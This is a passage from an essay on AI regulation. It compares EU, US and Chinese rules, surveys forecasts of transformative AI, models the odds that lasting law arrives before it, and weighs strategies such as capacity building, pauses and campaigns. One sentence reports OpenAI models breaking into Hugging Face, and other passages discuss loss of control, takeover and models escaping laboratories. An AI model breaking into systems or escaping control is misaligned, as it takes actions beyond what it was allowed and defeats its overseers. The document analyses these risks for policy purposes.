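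These Chinese rules do not cover models that companies develop or use internally without offering them to the public, so a laboratory could train and test a dangerous system without breaching them. The rules are comprehensive only if the main harm is what chatbots tell the public, and China has no general AI law that goes further.

### The milestones so far

| Milestone | European Union | United States | China |
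|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | January 2015: open letter | January 2015: open letter | By July 2017: State Council's plan |
| Organised demand | February 2017 or October 2020 | March to May 2023 | July 2017 |
| First binding rule | June 2024: AI Act | October 2023: Biden's order (revoked); September 2025: California's law | March 2022: recommendation algorithms |
| Comprehensive regime | June 2024, with full application due in August 2028 | None by December 2026 (censored) | None by December 2026 (censored) |
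| Durability test | August 2034 at the earliest | Not yet applicable | Not yet applicable |

The table covers rules written for AI in general or for its most advanced models. Some narrower rules are much older. Europe's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since 1995, and Nevada has regulated self-driving cars since 2011.

No general AI law is old enough to have passed the durability test. The AI Act will be ten years old in August 2034, but its duties for high-risk systems will by then have applied for less than seven years. If the ten years are counted from the day all its rules apply, the test moves to August 2038. The test cannot be applied as written in China because the governing party does not change. A change of leader would be the nearest substitute.

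A law can fail much sooner. Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months and did not survive the first change of governing party.

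## What follows if transformative AI is only a few years away?

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said that superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, was at least most of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind. Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. American campaigners began demanding binding AI rules in 2023, so on that forecast they would have seven years in total to win lasting regulation before then. By the main count, the quickest of the five older fields took ten years.

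### What the forecasters are predicting

Forecasts are hard to compare because people forecast different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the superhuman researcher in 2027.

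Other forecasts concern an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about how likely one is before 2029. The most alarming figure comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

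| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
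| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, with AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Regulation has to be in place before the point of no return, which is much harder to date than the arrival of a capability.

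These forecasts have changed quickly. METR, an independent evaluator, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario. A campaign for a law takes years, and its organisers cannot change their plan every time a forecast changes.

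Many experts are less certain. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

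*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each one is. In the 2027 scenario, transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreements about it. By 2035, governments have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to be in the lead. Forethought also expects that the later automation comes, the slower progress will be afterwards, which would give institutions more warning.

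### A race between a law and a technology

Suppose that comprehensive regulation and transformative AI each have a constant chance of arriving, at yearly rates r and a, and that neither affects the other. On any given day, the odds that regulation arrives rather than AI are r to a, so the chance that regulation comes first is r/(r+a).

The five older fields and the unfinished American privacy campaign suggest that lasting regulation arrives at a rate, r, of 2.9% to 4.1% a year, depending on the start dates and on which financial laws count. If transformative AI also arrives at a constant rate, a, the median wait is 0.693/a years, so a median of four years means a rate of about 17% a year. With r at 3.2%, regulation comes first about 16% of the time (3.2 / (3.2 + 17.3)).

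| Median wait for AI | Rate a | r = 2.9% | r = 3.2% | r = 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| 14 years | 0.05 | 37% | 39% | 45% |

One year roughly matches the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher, and fourteen years matches Erdil's median for full automation. Four years comes from reading Patel's "by 2030" as a median, although he did not call it one. The table also makes r look better known than it is. Across the full statistical range for r, about 1% to 8%, regulation would come first 6% to 30% of the time with a four-year median for AI, and 18% to 60% of the time with a fourteen-year median.

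The calculation applies to the United States. The European Union has already passed a comprehensive law by the same standard, though it may not cover models companies have not yet released.

Neither assumption behind the formula is realistic. A government can slow AI down, and alarming progress in AI can push a government to act. If legislators respond to progress, faster progress would also bring regulation sooner, and the table is too pessimistic. But AI companies become richer as their products improve, and they can spend the money on lobbying against rules.

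Constant rates are doubtful too. A constant rate with a four-year median implies a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives within a year and a 6% chance that it takes more than sixteen years. Few forecasters would accept both figures, but this matters little to the result. If AI were certain to arrive exactly four years from now, regulation would come first 12% of the time instead of 16%. The constant rate for regulation is a bigger problem, because a law's prospects can change completely within months, as the car safety bill's did in 1966. With three serious bills on frontier AI and a new majority in both houses of Congress, the chance of a federal law in 2027 is probably above the historical average.

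The formula also counts only the time until a law passes, and laws take time to work. If a law needs two years before it protects anyone, the 16% falls to 11%, and the 39% for a fourteen-year median falls to 36%. Two years would be quick, given that regulators had finished fewer than a third of Dodd-Frank's rules two years after it passed.

### Is the slow route useless?

The numbers invite a simple argument: building regulation takes decades and AI will take years, so people who worry about AI should give up on legislation and do something else. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

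1. Comprehensive regulation of AI will take decades.
2. Transformative AI is only a few years away.
3. Rules that fall short of a comprehensive regime do no good.
4. Rules that come after transformative AI do no good either.
5. The same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

"Decades" is too strong, because car safety and acid rain each took about ten years, and less on a stricter count. Some of the time for AI has also already passed, since the count for the United States starts in 2023. American AI law would arrive in 2033 if it took as long as car safety did, and in 2041 if it took 18 years, the median of all six histories. At the pace of any of the six, it would not be finished by 2030, but at the pace of three of them it would be finished by 2040, Erdil's date.

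Years of campaigning do not necessarily bring regulation closer. In a model where the chance of success is the same every year, a campaign that has run for three years is no closer to success than one that has just started. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues suggests that the chance may even fall, since issues that stayed unresolved for two years became less likely to see change. The stock of drafts, staff and allies may have improved, though. Drafts were useful in 1938, when Congress added a rule on new drugs to a nearly finished bill.

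AI could also move up the political agenda faster than tobacco or acid rain did, and the 2026 election suggests that it already has. But attention alone does not produce a law, as tobacco campaigners found after the industry's documents leaked. And if voters worry mainly about jobs and data centres, legislators may pass laws on those and none on dangerous models.

#### Do partial rules help?

The weakest premise is that partial rules do no good. Smoking in the United States roughly halved before Congress passed a comprehensive law. California and the EU already have some rules for the most advanced models, and these would matter in 2027, when a comprehensive American law might still be a draft.

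A legislature can extend an early rule later, as Congress did with the drug law and governments did with the Montreal Protocol. But extensions can be slow. Congress took 24 years to strengthen the drug law and 14 to replace the vague steamboat act of 1838. Some early laws also make later ones harder, as the cigarette label law of 1965 did. On short timelines there would be no time to repair such a mistake, so a partial rule should at least leave states and agencies free to go further.

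#### Learning from repeated harms

A more serious objection is that earlier regulators learned from harms that kept happening. Tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, which gave researchers data and Congress another chance each time a bill failed. Three steamboat disasters led to three successive laws. The worst outcome of AI may be an irreversible loss of human control, after which legislators could not write a better law.

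*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions work at their usual speed. It compares this to experiencing the last hundred years of inventions while awake for only 100 minutes a day. Regulators would face new problems before they had learned from the old ones. At that pace, a ten-year campaign like the one for car safety would produce a law about a century of progress behind the technology.

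But not every AI failure will be final. Near misses like the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face can teach regulators a lot if companies have to report them, though a much more capable model could fail in ways that regulators couldn't have predicted from earlier incidents. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

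#### Planning for several dates

Even someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely date for transformative AI has reason to care about later dates. Take someone who gives Forethought's scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045 probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If regulation has a 3.2% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already, it has a 3% chance of being in place by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2035 and 46% by the end of 2045. The weighted chance that regulation comes before transformative AI is 18%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the two later dates, so for this person, pushing for a comprehensive law is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives after 2027.

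Whether it is worth working on a law that takes years to build depends on how much the law would help if transformative AI arrives soon or later, as well as on whether it passes in time. Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is higher if AI arrives soon, which favours work that produces results quickly. Mowshowitz advises against plans that would take until after 2027 to work, and against plans that fail if nothing decisive has happened by then.

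### What people propose to do instead

In late 2022, some people working on AI governance concluded that if AI as capable as humans arrived before 2030, national laws would come too late to do much good. They preferred to work with the few leading companies, whose staff could adopt safety measures without waiting for legislation. Some advised against publicising the danger, since governments that learned how powerful AI could become might join the race to build it. Critics replied that companies rarely accept expensive safeguards unless a state makes them.

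Governments have since done more than the pessimists expected, including forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the companies acted before most legislators did. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, mostly voluntarily. California now requires large developers to publish such plans. Seat belts similarly went from optional to standard equipment before the law required them. Work inside companies can therefore give legislators something to copy, and it is useful even if no law comes.

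#### Capacity before rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate later. Their case assumes only that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that how to govern it is deeply uncertain, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. They think optimists and pessimists about AI should both be able to agree on this approach.

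Winter and Bullock's proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models before release, and better security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They also want definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They expect all this to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies very little.

The stock market's circuit breakers support this approach, because the Securities and Exchange Commission could approve them quickly with powers it already had. Acid rain is a warning, because politicians used government research as an excuse to postpone controls. Winter and Bullock avoid part of this problem by asking for legal authority as well as information, but companies tend to resist such authority, so the programme may be more controversial than the two hope. Governments can also dismantle capacity, as the staff cuts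 at the consumer finance bureau show. If AI automates its own research in 2027, an agency that starts hiring now will hardly be ready.

#### Pausing, and campaigning for a pause

The AI Futures Project sees the same urgency but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow developing their most advanced models, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and no company would then dare to slow down. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty.

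A treaty by the end of 2027 would be very fast, since even the Montreal Protocol took four years from the first proposal for international controls. A pause that companies agreed among themselves, or that a government imposed with existing powers, could come sooner but would be as easy to lift as the export controls on Anthropic's models. Advocates of a pause therefore still need a law eventually, and a pause would give legislators more time to pass one.

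#### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) against mobilising the public, which is the obvious step if time is short. He points out that useful policies for AI keep changing with the technology, while a popular movement needs a simple demand that it can repeat for years. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

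Road safety campaigners could change their demands from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. No comparable measure exists for the risk of losing control of AI, so Leicht expects a mass movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

He also thinks that organised campaigning could discredit existing support. In his view, the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws in 2025 because politicians believed that opposition to the suspension was genuine. If donors interested in AI safety had visibly built that opposition, the companies could have dismissed it as manufactured. He would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as young people, artists or workers.

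The history of tobacco supports Leicht's preference for narrow issues, since campaigners did better with local smoking restrictions than with general demands to Congress. But those campaigners were an organised movement that kept going for decades. Without such a movement, an industry can weaken a law once public attention fades, as happened with Dodd-Frank. Leicht's advice is also harder to follow now that AI is an election issue, because politicians and unions will mobilise voters on it whether or not safety groups take part.

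#### If people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues question the idea that society has only until very capable AI arrives to prepare for it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, an AI might design a promising drug in a day, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials. They propose reforming institutions to use AI well and making society more resilient to its misuse and failures.

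On this view, there is much more time for the slow route than the forecasts suggest, because hospitals, courts and employers would still be adapting to AI long after it could do their work. That is plausible for most of AI's effects on jobs, medicine and public services. It is less reassuring if a model escapes from a laboratory or helps someone steal secrets while still inside one, because that harm can occur before any hospital or court adopts the model. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that better defences outside the laboratory limit the damage, which is another reason to build them before anyone knows which forecast is right.

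Forethought recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives sooner. It recommends that funders who want to prevent an AI takeover plan for dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027. Helping a candidate win a state or junior national office makes more sense if it arrives in 2035 or 2045, because by then the candidate might be senior enough to write the law.
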